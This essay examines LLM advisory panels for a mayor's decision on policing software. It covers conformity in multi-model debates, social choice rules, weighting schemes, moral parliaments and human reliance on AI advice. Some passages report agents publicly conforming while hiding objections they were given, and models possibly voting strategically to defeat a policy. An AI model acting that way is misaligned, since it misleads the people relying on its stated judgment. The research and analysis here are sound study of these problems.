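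A panel of models from different companies at least has disagreements to discuss. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash decide who was to blame in 1,000 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose the posts that had divided commenters most.

In the first format, two models gave their verdicts and reasons at the same time. If they disagreed, each read the other's response and answered again, for up to four rounds. They were told to change a verdict if necessary, but not merely to reach agreement. GPT and Claude initially agreed on 66.1% of the dilemmas, and GPT and Gemini on 53.6%. The last column below divides each model's changes by the number of dilemmas on which the pair initially disagreed.

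| Pair | Model | Changed its first verdict (all dilemmas) | Changed its first verdict (disputed dilemmas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT and Claude | GPT | 3.1% | 9% |
| | Claude | 28.2% | 83% |
| GPT and Gemini | GPT | 0.6% | 1% |
| | Gemini | 41.2% | 89% |
| Claude and Gemini | Claude | 34.1% | about 70% |
| | Gemini | 33.3% | about 70% |

GPT hardly ever changed its verdict, so when it and another model came to agree, the other model had nearly always adopted GPT's original verdict. This was true of at least 87% of the disputes GPT settled with Claude and 98% of those it settled with Gemini. GPT was also the most lenient of the three, so the discussions mostly made the other models more lenient. GPT cleared the narrator of blame in about 80% of its first verdicts, compared with a little over half for the other two.

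The second format makes it doubtful that GPT won because it had better arguments. In this format the models spoke in turn, and the second speaker read the first one's verdict before giving its own. In the opening round, GPT agreed with Claude nearly 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, far more often than when the two answered separately. Claude agreed only about 40% of the time when GPT spoke first. If GPT had better arguments, it should have disagreed more often when it spoke second.

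Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated how much a model's odds of giving a verdict rose when one other model had already given it in the same round. The odds rose 8.7-fold for GPT and 5.2-fold for Gemini, but hardly at all for Claude. If GPT would otherwise have chosen a verdict 20% of the time, one earlier model choosing it would raise that to 68%. Although GPT was the most influenced by others' verdicts before giving its own, it was the least likely of the three to change its verdict afterward.

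When all three models took turns, they almost always agreed, but the speaking order could determine what they agreed on. When GPT spoke first and Claude last, the models cleared the narrator in more than 70% of the dilemmas. The effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. The same risk arises wherever models see earlier verdicts, for example when AI reviewers read one another's reviews.

Some evidence suggests that the models' reasons changed along with their verdicts. An AI judge listed the values in each explanation, such as personal autonomy or honest communication. In disputes that ended in agreement, the overlap between the two models' values grew by 30% to 60%, compared with 6% to 17% in disputes that did not. Those values may have led the models to agree, or the models may have cited them to justify a verdict they had already accepted. The researchers ran each experiment only once,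 and newer models have replaced all three they tested.

### The pull of the majority

Experiments in which models exchange no arguments show how strongly a majority alone influences them. *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, studies groups of AI agents choosing between two options. An earlier version of the paper reports that the majority's influence weakens as a group grows, so a panel of five is not protected by its small size.

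In a follow-up, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, used 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as rehabilitative and punitive justice. Each group typically consisted of 50 copies of one of nine models. At each step, one agent saw a list of the others' current opinions and replied with the one it wanted to support. It received no arguments and no record of its own earlier choice. The probability that it chose the first opinion closely followed this formula:

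P = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 when all the models support the second opinion to +1 when all support the first. h is the model's own lean, and β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1.

A model with β = 2 and h = 0.2 chooses the first opinion 69% of the time in an evenly divided group, but only 17% of the time when four out of five agents support the second. A large group that started with that four-to-one split would settle with about 94% of its members supporting the second opinion, even though each would usually choose the first in an evenly divided group.

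Real groups behaved this way on some questions. Groups of Gemma 3 agents that started evenly divided came to favour classifying people by gender identity rather than biological sex. When 90% of the agents started out favouring biological sex, almost every group stayed on that side. On renewable energy against fossil fuels, however, Gemma's own lean was strong enough to decide the outcome from any starting point. The theory implies that groups could get stuck on the side their model leans against for more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma and about 30% with GPT-5 Mini.

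These conditions favour conformity, since the agents had no arguments to weigh and the researchers had switched reasoning off or kept it to a minimum. A group of copies of one model would also rarely start so far from that model's own lean unless someone had set it up that way. A mixed panel could easily start that far from one member's lean, because one model may lean yes while the other four lean no.

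An ally can help a dissenter resist the majority. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after actors had given an obviously wrong answer. People conformed much less if even one other person disagreed with the group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested models against seven peers and varied how many of the peers rejected the wrong answer. Small models followed the wrong answer 27.8% of the time with no allies, 29.2% with one, and 3.5% with four, a majority of the peers. Large models conformed only 7.1% of the time without an ally, and less with each one added. They may conform more often on a contested question, where no answer is plainly wrong.

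### Group answers that solo answers do not predict

*MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025) found that a group's answer after discussion may be more extreme than its members' individual answers. Six models from different companies rated their agreement with 90 moral statements, on topics such as sharing food with a stranger or causing pain in order to develop a painkiller. Each model rated the statements alone, in a group of six copies of the same model, and in a mixed group with one of each model. After four rounds of discussion, the mixed group's ratings often differed from the average of its members' solo ratings and tended to be closer to the ends of the scale.

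An AI judge also classified the reasons the models gave. It found peer pressure in 62.8% of the relevant responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30.7% of those from the mixed group and 0.2% of those from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The stated reasons may not be the real causes. The researchers had also chosen instructions that led most groups to a single answer, so other instructions might produce less conformity. Still, differences this large suggest that replacing one member could change how a whole panel behaves.

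Discussion did not eliminate the models' sensitivity to wording. Erisken and colleagues reversed both the statements and the rating scale, which should have left the ratings unchanged. But ratings of statements about harming some people to help others changed substantially, both in groups and in single models.

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured single exchanges to see how a group can move outside the range of its members' initial opinions. A model was told, for example, that it had given a claim a 50% chance of being true and that a peer had said 65%. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of the revised estimates fell outside the range between the two numbers. Much of this was drift that also occurred without a peer, but a remainder of 4% to 38% went against that drift. Dhayalkar tested only small models, mostly on factual claims. In groups, such movements can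 add up over many exchanges, and the wording of the peers' messages affected where simulated groups ended up.

The number of participants matters too. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that interaction can strengthen a model's bias, create a new one or reverse it. In an example from City St George's, the London university where some of the researchers work, single Llama agents preferred the word "straight" to "gay". Groups of six or more settled on "gay", a reversal that tests of groups of five would not have revealed.

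### Integrating views or converging on one

Agreement is a poor measure of how good a discussion was. Supporters and opponents of policing software might come to agree that the decision depends on how many extra police stops the software would cause and how the city spreads them across districts, and still disagree about whether to buy it. They would have made progress, because each side would understand what the other's position depends on. Political scientists call this meta-consensus, a shared understanding of how the relevant considerations bear on the options.

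In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) proposes three conditions for good deliberation: participants justify their claims and engage respectfully with one another, the discussion improves their shared understanding, and they start with different perspectives. Flechtner considers all three necessary, because a polite discussion may still achieve nothing, and people who agreed from the start may seem to have reached a consensus through discussion.

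To measure shared understanding, researchers have each participant rate statements about the issue and rank the policy options, before and after the discussion. For every pair of participants, they calculate the correlation between the two people's ratings and the correlation between their rankings. A pair is consistent if the two correlations match, even if both are negative because the two people disagree on both. The index of shared understanding is 1 minus twice the average gap between the two correlations. A pair whose ratings correlate at 0.6 and whose rankings correlate at 0.3 has a gap of 0.3 and a score of 0.4.

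Flechtner reports 1,980 runs with groups of five agents on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. As a baseline, the agents in a third of the runs answered the survey twice without a discussion.

| Measure | Human groups | Groups of models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the discussion (0 to 4) | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Gain in shared understanding | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Distance between participants beforehand | 18.8 | 6.5 |
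| Distance between participants afterwards | 17.6 | 6.8 |

The figures for shared understanding and distance come from groups that had detailed instructions on how to deliberate. These groups conducted the discussion about as well as human groups, but their shared understanding increased less than a third as much, and statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether that gain was real. Shared understanding increased most on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and declined on healthcare reform in Switzerland and begging in Uppsala, Sweden. In the transcripts, agents usually elaborated different parts of one position and rarely defended incompatible ones.

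Flechtner also argues that models reverse the human pattern, because people moved closer together and models moved apart. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the distance between models grew by only about 4%, and groups that start so close together have little room to converge. Most groups also consisted of copies of one model with the same instructions, so their similarity came partly from the study's design. Groups of agents from different companies are a fairer comparison for the mayor's panel. They started about 9.5 apart, half the human distance, and moved apart by a similarly small amount.

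A pilot study with 60 discussions assigned agents value profiles based on real assembly members. The agents then started further apart than people do (27.7), but their shared understanding did not improve. They came to agree more about the considerations but not about the policies, whereas people had moved further on policies. Assigning opposing roles to the mayor's models might therefore produce a livelier debate without better integration. This evidence is only suggestive because the pilot covered just three topics and two models.

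### Designs that limit conformity

The simplest precaution against models swaying one another is to collect each model's verdict and reasons before it sees the others'. In Hu and Qu's experiment, when the models judged alone, the majority wrongly flagged 21.6% of the harmless items. When every model was shown a message in which six simulated peers called the item harmful, without giving reasons, the majority flagged all of the harmless items. One of these, from the set of everyday moral cases, was returning a lost wallet to its owner.

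Models that disagreed with the message switched 75% of the time when it called an item harmful, but only 17% of the time when it called the item safe. If policy advice works similarly, an objection to the software would spread through the panel more easily than a reassurance. However, the peers in this experiment were scripted, and the largest of the six models changed little. The result shows that voting privately keeps a misleading message from influencing the votes, but not that a discussion goes better if it starts with private votes.

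The evidence from the Reddit disputes is more direct, but mixed. GPT conformed far less when it had already given a verdict, but Claude and Gemini still gave in to GPT in most of their disagreements with it. Giving a verdict first may also keep a model from accepting a good argument. Private verdicts are therefore most useful as a record. If the panel votes four to one before the discussion and five to nil afterwards, the mayor should see both results.

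The instructions to the models should not ask for consensus. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to balance agreement against correctness, GPT changed its verdict five times as often when paired with Claude and 18 times as often when paired with Gemini. Agreement between GPT and Gemini rose from 82.6% to 92.7%, but some changes did not produce agreement because two models answering at the same time sometimes swapped positions.

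It may also be worth collecting a private verdict at the end. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), researchers gave most agents in a group a private objection to a policy and told them to share their thoughts "while fitting in". GPT-4o-mini agents conformed publicly 55% to 65% of the time. The instruction makes this unsurprising, but the result shows that an agent's public statement can hide an objection in its prompt.

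The mayor's office could also test whether a model changed its verdict because of the other models' arguments or because of the tally. It would show some new copies of that model only the arguments, and show other new copies only the tally. The separation would be imperfect, because arguments often reveal which side they support. If the tally alone is enough to change the verdict, the office should rely on the private votes. If it takes a particular argument, the mayor's staff can judge that argument themselves.

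## Can a better rule than majority voting help?

Whether or not the models discuss a question first, someone has to combine their final answers into one result. The mayor's office used a simple majority, which raises the question of whether another rule would better handle shared error and shared leaning. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules for combining individual choices into a collective one, shows that majority rule is hard to improve on when there are two options. With more options, or with several linked questions, every rule has a serious drawback, and deciding which drawback to accept is often a value judgment.

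### Two options and three

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for two options that meets four conditions:

1. It gives a result (yes, no or a tie) for every possible set of votes.
2. It treats the voters alike, so it doesn't matter which model cast which vote.
3. It treats the options alike, so reversing every vote reverses the result.
4. If yes is tied or ahead and one more model switches to yes, yes wins.

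An office that accepts all four conditions has to use majority rule, but it need not accept them. Treating the voters alike counts the weakest model's vote as much as the best model's. Treating the options alike means the city needs no stronger case for adopting the software than for rejecting it. A mayor who thinks installing a harmful system is worse than missing a useful one could give up the third condition and require four yes votes out of five. May's theorem also holds whatever the quality of the votes, even if each is decided by a coin toss.

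Now suppose the office adds a third option, a trial in one district, and asks the models to rank all three.

| Models | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Citywide use | Trial | No software | Safety comes first |
| 2 | Trial | No software | Citywide use | The city should not rely on an untested tool |
| 1 | No software | Citywide use | Trial | One district should not carry the whole burden |

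Citywide use beats the trial by three votes to two, the trial beats no software by four to one, and no software beats citywide use by three to two. This is a Condorcet cycle, so whatever the city chooses, a majority of the models rank another option higher. Each model's ranking is coherent, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined by majority vote. The cycles in earlier tests came from inconsistent choices by single models.

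If the office compares two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result. Other rules avoid the circle but pick different winners. Instant-runoff voting removes the option with the fewest first choices, here the no-software option. The vote of the one model that ranked it first passes to citywide use, which wins three to two. The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, and the trial wins with six points to citywide use's five.

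Cycles are fairly uncommon. If five models ranked three options at random, a cycle would occur about 7% of the time, and similar models should produce cycles less often. The absence of a cycle may therefore only reflect the models' similarity.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet four modest conditions at once. The rule must work for every combination of rankings, and it must rank one option above another whenever every voter does. Its ranking of two options must depend only on how the voters rank those two, and no single voter may always determine the group ranking. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, warns against reading such theorems as proof that nobody can combine opinions. Many usable rules exist, but they can give different answers, so someone has to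 choose among them.

### When the majority contradicts itself

Majority voting can also fail when one question depends on others. Suppose all five models agree that the city should adopt the software only if it is both effective and fair, and they answer as follows.

| Models | Is it effective? | Is it fair? | Should the city adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
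| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | No, 4–1 |

The panel's majority answers are that the software is effective, that it is fair, and that it should be rejected, although each model's own answers are consistent. The mayor's original four noes could have come about this way. Philosophers call this problem, which arose in legal scholarship, the discursive dilemma. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014) gives the classic case. Two of three judges find that there was a contract, and two find that the defendant broke it. Only one judge finds both, so the other two would rule for the defendant.

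Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, shows that this dilemma and the Condorcet cycle have the same source. Majority voting cannot produce a contradiction if every consistency requirement reduces to links between two yes/no judgments, but otherwise it can. "If it is effective and fair, adopt it" links three judgments, as does "if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C". Any two majorities of the same panel share at least one member, who holds both majority views, so those two views must be consistent. Three majorities may share no member, so their views can conflict even when each member is consistent.

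In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem applies when voters judge two premises and a conclusion that requires both. No rule can then meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of answers in which each voter is consistent and answers every question.
- Its own result is consistent and answers every question.
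- It treats the voters alike.
- It treats the questions alike, so whether the group accepts a statement depends only on who accepts it, in the same way for every statement.

The proof for five models starts from the last two conditions, which imply that the rule must accept or reject a statement based only on how many votes the statement has. Suppose two models accept both premises, one accepts only effectiveness, one accepts only fairness and one accepts neither. Each premise then has three votes and adoption has two. If a statement has three votes, its denial has two, and the rule must accept exactly one of them. Accepting statements with three votes means accepting both premises and rejecting adoption, which is a contradiction. Accepting those with two votes instead means rejecting both premises and accepting adoption, which is also a contradiction.

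Every way to avoid the contradiction gives up one of the conditions. The office could follow a single model, but that would not treat the voters alike. Or it could let the panel take a position only when at least four of the five models agree. Any three groups of four models out of five share a member, so this rule can't produce a contradiction here, but it leaves some questions unanswered. In the mayor's example, the panel would reject the software and take no position on whether it was effective or fair, which reasonably describes the models' judgments.

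### Voting on reasons or on the verdict

The two best-known solutions are to vote on the premises and deduce the verdict from the results, or to vote only on the verdict and take no collective position on the premises. In the mayor's example, the same answers from the models lead to adopting the software under the first method and rejecting it under the second.

Each method tends to make a different mistake. The table shows how often each method gives the correct verdict if each model is independently right 70% of the time about each premise.

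| The truth about the software | Voting on the premises | Voting on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Effective and fair | 70% | 48% |
| Only one of the two | 86% | 93% |
| Neither | 97% | 99% |

Voting on the verdict misses more than half of the good policies because a model usually has to be right about both premises to vote for one, which happens only 49% of the time. Voting on the premises approves many more of the good policies but also more of the bad ones. Which method is better depends on how often proposals are good and on which mistake would be worse for the city.

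Voting on the premises also requires the office to write the premises. "Only if it is both effective and fair" rules out unfair software however effective it is. Someone who thinks that a large enough fall in burglary could outweigh some unfairness would reject that rule, so the office has made a contested judgment before any model answers. The method also gives models more opportunities to answer strategically. A model that considers the software effective but unfair could defeat the policy by denying that it is effective as well. Endriss and colleagues prove that working out such a manipulation is computationally hard in general, but with two premises and five voters anyone can see how to do it.

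Separating the premises may help mainly by letting the office choose which ones to put to the models, rather than by improving the vote. The office could use the models' estimates of effectiveness, which the city could check in a trial, and leave fairness to residents or their representatives. If the office also asks the panel about fairness, and the models have all learned the same idea of it, voting on premises will carry that idea into the verdict.

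### Copies of voters and copies of options

Suppose the company behind the single yes sells four more versions of its model and the office adds them all to the panel. The panel now votes five to four for the software, though nobody has offered a new argument. Majority rule was attractive because it treats all voters alike, but any rule that does so ignores where the votes come from and cannot prevent this kind of stacking.

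One remedy is to give each family of models a single vote. Bugaud (2026) tested this in *Hidden Clones* with 17 models that answer questions about pictures. The models came from eight families, and five of them came from the same family. The ordinary method weighted each model's vote by its accuracy. The family method held a weighted vote within each family, then another among the eight family answers.

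On the 2.5% of questions where the best model was right and the majority wrong, family voting raised accuracy from 0% to 26%. The ordinary vote scored zero there more or less by definition, so almost any different rule would have gained something. On the 48% of questions where both the best model and the majority were right but some models were wrong, family voting lost 1.5 points. The gain is worth about 0.65 points overall and the loss about 0.7, so they roughly cancel. A version that gave more weight to the more accurate families gained half a point overall, but it lost 0.6 points on a different test that required reading text in pictures, because the largest family was especially good at that.

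Family voting protects the mayor against a company that floods the panel with versions of its product, but the office has to decide what a family is and whether each deserves an equal say. For example, if one company trained its model on another's answers, the office has to decide whether the two models are one family or two. Error patterns give some guidance, since Bugaud could largely reconstruct the families from them without using the models' names. But the errors of models from different families were still strongly correlated (0.53, compared with 0.67 within families), and giving each family one vote doesn't correct for that.

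Near-copies among the options cause a different problem. Suppose three of the models now favour adoption and two oppose it. If the ballot lists three almost identical products instead of "adopt", and each supporter picks a different one, "no software" wins with two votes against one for each product. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed a condition called independence of clones to rule this out. Options are clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. Adding or removing clones should not change whether the winner is one of the clones or some other option. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) adapts the condition to the training of AI models on human feedback, where near-identical answers can similarly distort the result.

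Instant-runoff voting is one of the few rules that meet Tideman's condition. In the example, it removes the products one at a time and transfers their votes until the last product beats "no software" by three to two. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method also meet the condition, and both compare the options in pairs. Ranked pairs accepts the pairwise results in order, starting with the largest majority, and skips any that would complete a cycle. The Schulze method compares options through chains of victories and measures each chain's strength by its narrowest victory. In the mayor's three-way cycle, both methods leave a tie between citywide use and the trial.

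Real options are seldom perfect clones. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) proves that with four or more options, none of these three rules is guaranteed to resist near-clones, however few voters rank something else between them. But in data from Scottish local elections, figure-skating judges and small deliberating groups, the closer two options were to being clones, the less likely removing one was to change the result, especially under rules that meet Tideman's condition. These rules are worth using if the mayor's ballot has several options, but they can't protect against copies among the voters or add a good option that the office left off.

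### Weighting models by reliability

If some models judge better than others, giving them equal votes wastes information. A standard formula weights a model that is right with probability p by log(p / (1 − p)), so a model that is right 90% of the time counts more than five times as much as one that is right 60% of the time. On factual questions, we can measure p with a test.

On moral questions, Yuan and colleagues instead judge each model by how well its ratings fit the panel's common pattern. They deliberately aimed for consensus, putting "coherence over correctness".

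Their method handles noise well. They added a fake model that rated every act either 0 or 1 at random. Plain averaging gave a result that agreed more with the fake model than with any real one, because the fake model's extreme ratings outweighed the others' moderate ones. The fake model had little influence under their method.

A model that dissents on principle is a harder case. Yuan and colleagues distinguish a plausible alternative view from poor understanding, but their method measures only how a model's ratings relate to the consensus, and that relationship could be the same in both cases. If one model regularly gave high ratings where the others gave low ones, the formula would even treat that model's approval as evidence that an act was unacceptable.

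The researchers also retrained an outlier, Llama 2 13B, a small model from 2023 that often departed from the consensus when it applied deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules) and utilitarianism. They adjusted how the model represented the names of those theories. In a panel of four models, its agreement score rose from 38 to 59 out of 100 for deontology and from 42 to 50 for utilitarianism. The researchers take such improvement as a sign that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge. But it mainly shows that the consensus was regular enough to learn, since a model can learn any regular pattern, including a shared bias. In a panel of four Llama models that agreed poorly, retraining the outlier reduced its agreement.

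In effect, the method defines good moral judgment as agreement with the other models. It can remove a careless or erratic voter but can't correct a lean that most of the panel shares. As the tests on correlated errors showed, weights estimated from the votes alone may be higher for models that err together. An office that wanted weights with a clearer meaning could base them on how well each model predicted residents' answers to earlier surveys, which would make the residents' opinion the standard.

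### Weights that change with the option

A more ambitious scheme would vary the weights with the circumstances, for example by giving less weight to forecasts when data are scarce. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, prove that varying the weights this way can override a unanimous judgment. In their example, a firefighting robot can save either a store of scarce insulin, which many diabetics may need, or an unconscious patient in another room. The robot combines the scores of two ethical theories. Act utilitarianism scores each act by its consequences. Two-level utilitarianism scores an act by a rule, such as saving lives in danger, where it has one, and by its consequences where it doesn't.

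| Theory | Score for the insulin | Weight | Score for the patient | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Weighted average | 2.2 | | 2.6 | |

Both theories give the insulin the higher score, yet the robot saves the patient. Its computer is too slow to calculate consequences reliably, so the only dependable score is two-level utilitarianism's 3 for the patient, which comes from a rule. The scheme therefore gives that theory more weight when scoring the patient but not when scoring the insulin. Had the weights stayed at 0.6 and 0.4 for both options, the patient would have scored 1.2 and the robot would have saved the insulin. With fixed weights, an option that every theory scores higher always has the higher average, so the result never contradicts a unanimous ranking.

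Szabo and Modgil don't regard the result as a defect, and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within separate groups reverses in the total. In 1973, for example, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted men at a higher rate than women overall, although four of its six largest departments admitted women at a higher rate. This was mainly because more women applied to the departments that were hard to get into. In Szabo and Modgil's view, a rule that always respects unanimity can ignore good reasons to distrust some of the scores.

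They are right that agreement based on poor calculations deserves little trust. But the mayor would struggle to explain to residents why the city chose an option that every adviser rated worse. It would be simpler to use the same weights for every option and report separately that the forecasts are unreliable. This gives up some of the available information for a result people can follow.

### Solving for the most consistent reasons

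A different approach collects reasons and derives the verdict from them. *Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to human comments on 600 of the most disputed posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-5.1 read each comment and recorded four yes/no judgments about the narrator: whether they did harm, intended harm, showed empathy and apologised. It also scored the comment from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including fairness and how well the commenter justified the judgment.

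A comment's weight on harm and intent is its score for justification plus its score for deliberation, multiplied by its score for lack of bias. A similar formula covers empathy and apology. Weights therefore run from 2 to 50, so one comment can count as much as 25 others. A program called a constraint solver then finds the set of four answers that contradicts the least total weight of comments. Fixed rules turn those answers into a verdict:

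- If there was no unjustified harm, the narrator is not to blame.
- If the harm was intentional, the narrator is to blame.
- If it was accidental and the narrator showed empathy or apologised, nobody is to blame.
- If it was accidental and the narrator did neither, everyone is to blame.

Munir and colleagues gave the solver no rules linking the four judgments, so it does the same as four separate weighted votes. The whole method is a form of voting on premises, and its verdicts are consistent because the fixed rules produce them.

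The method changed the forum's verdict on 372 of the 600 posts, or 62%, mostly from clearing the narrator to blaming them. The forum's official verdict is the label on the highest-scoring comment, although the researchers describe these changes as overturning majority verdicts. They also chose posts that deeply divided commenters, so any new rule would have changed many results. They did not report what an ordinary count of the comments would have given, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the weights, the fixed rules or ignoring upvotes.

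The researchers attribute the stricter verdicts to better reasoning, saying that careful commenters notice what a narrator leaves out. The fixed rules could also be the cause, because the method never uses the commenters' own verdicts. For example, a comment saying that the narrator meant to hurt a bullying relative and was right to do so counts towards blaming the narrator if GPT-5.1 records harm and intent. On 50 posts, human reviewers agreed with the method's verdict 86% of the time, which is some evidence that the results are sensible, though the researchers acknowledge that the reviewers were few and fairly similar to one another.

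If the mayor's office treated the five models' explanations in this way, it could at least see which premise decided the result. But this would shift a lot of power to whoever wrote the fixed rules and to the one model that scored the explanations. If that model scored arguments about crime figures as better justified than arguments about dignity, it would tilt every result, and the solver could not detect the bias.

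### A parliament of ethical theories

The rules so far combine the answers of whichever models are on the panel. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, start instead from ethical theories. They propose that a person who is unsure which theory is right should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

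Newberry and Ord give the example of a diner choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. The diner gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to a view that also counts animals such as pigs but not clams, 10% to one that counts all animals, and 20% to a rule against eating pork. If the diner follows the most likely theory, they choose the pork pie. If they choose the dish most likely to be permissible, they choose the linguine, at 50%. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, to which no delegate would strongly object.

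The voting rule is meant to encourage such compromises. Each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose a city's parliament has 45 delegates who put safety first and 55 who put equal treatment first. Safety delegates value full adoption of the policing software at 10 and rejection at 0, and the others value them the other way round. A third option, limited use with a cap on police stops, is worth 8 to the safety delegates and 7 to the others. Under majority rule, the 55 can reject the software, so they have no reason to bargain. Under this lottery, if everyone votes for their favourite, the safety delegates can expect 4.5 and the others 5.5, so both sides do better by agreeing on limited use.

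A lottery could still pick an option with hardly any support. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the delegates bargain in the belief that a lottery will decide, and then choosing the option with the most votes. The delegates can be deceived this way because they are imaginary.

The design deals with several earlier problems. Splitting utilitarianism into ten variants doesn't increase its power, because the variants share utilitarianism's existing delegates, whereas each new version of a model adds a vote to a panel. A theory also can't take over just because it treats the stakes as enormous. If the diner added up each theory's scores, a theory that treated killing an insect as at least as bad as killing a person could dominate the total even at very low credence, but in the parliament it would have only a few delegates.

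Condorcet cycles remain, and Newberry and Ord call them a major theoretical defect. If the parliament takes decisions one at a time, it may make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than some other series. Taking all decisions together would solve this, but nobody could work out the result. Newberry and Ord also concede that specifying the parliament fully may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. Setting the credences requires a further value judgment, and the procedure cannot correct bad ones.

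Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler proposed an automated version with AI delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express. Each delegate writes an answer, the other delegates revise it in turn, and all of them score the final versions from 0 to 1. The answer with the highest weighted total wins. This last step is closer to adding up scores than to Newberry and Ord's vote, although the revisions serve some of the same purpose as bargaining.

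They tested only the scoring. Claude, Bard and ChatGPT saw 40 example answers with human scores for each theory and then scored 20 new ones. Their error was 57% lower on average than when the same models gave a single score for all three theories. A single score can't match three different ones, so an improvement was almost guaranteed, and the test doesn't show whether the delegates would reach good compromises. The human scores are also debatable. For example, the answer that it is wrong to take organs from prisoners by force has a utilitarian score of 0, which many utilitarians would dispute.

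Even so, a parliament can take the result outside the range of values that the models already show, which votes and weights cannot do because they only blend the models' answers. In the study of trade-offs between values, no model put autonomy first, but the mayor's office could reserve seats for autonomy and instruct a model to argue for it. The office would have to decide how many seats to reserve, and the models playing the delegates might drift back to their default values. It could at least run the parliament with several seat allocations and publish all the results, so that residents could see whether the recommendation depended on the allocation.

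## What people do with a panel's answer

The mayor still has to decide about the software, however the office combines the models' answers. A panel usually advises someone, so its influence depends on how that person interprets a split or unanimous result. If the models share a bias, it does little harm when the mayor treats the panel as one opinion among many, but it may lead the mayor to cancel the public hearings if five noes are taken for five separate assessments.

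### Experiments with several AI advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, measured how people respond to one, three or five AI advisers. The 348 participants were online workers who did the tasks in Japanese. Each judged 50 cases from short profiles, predicting either whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see a partner again. They answered alone first, then read the advisers' predictions and reasons, and gave a final answer.

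The advisers were decision trees, which are simple programs that sort cases through a series of tests. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation for each prediction. Every tree was right on exactly 70% of the cases. People were right about 64% of the time before they saw any advice.

Three advisers helped more than one did on two of the tasks, income and dating. Average accuracy on income was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. Median accuracy on dating was about 68% with three and about 64% with one. On reoffending, the number of advisers made no significant difference. Five advisers did not do significantly better than one on any task.

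How far the advisers agreed mattered much more than how many there were. The table shows how often people with five advisers switched to the majority's answer after first disagreeing with it.

| Split among the five advisers | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five to none | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four to one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Three to two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Tsuchiya and Baba describe people's response to unanimous advice as overreliance, and recommend showing minority views to counter it. Some of that reliance was sensible, because the advisers were more accurate when they all agreed. On the income task with three advisers, people with a correct answer kept it against a mistaken majority 60% of the time if one adviser dissented, and 21% if none did. However, people with a wrong answer accepted a correct majority's advice 46% of the time if one adviser dissented, and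 90% if none did. The pattern was similar on the other tasks. Dissent made people less willing to follow the majority, but there is little sign that it helped them tell a right majority from a wrong one.

Unanimous advice from five advisers raised people's confidence on all three tasks. A four-to-one split left it about the same, and a three-to-two split lowered it on two of the tasks. In the mayor's case, the lone yes might therefore keep the mayor from becoming more confident, but not make the mayor less confident.

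Some participants said they treated the majority as a statistical signal, while others felt pressured. "Repeated similar opinions felt pressuring," one wrote. In a second experiment, Tsuchiya and Baba gave the advisers names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone. On average, these changes affected neither accuracy nor reliance on the advisers.

None of these tasks was a question of value, because each had a recorded outcome. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend comes closest. The prediction is factual, but deciding how much risk justifies keeping someone in prison is a value judgment. People followed the advisers less on that task than on the income task, and one participant explained that they couldn't let the AI take responsibility.

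### When there is no recorded outcome

In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had 94 people discuss two social issues with one, three or five AI agents. The agents supported the participant's view on one issue and opposed it on the other. The arguments were the same however many agents delivered them.

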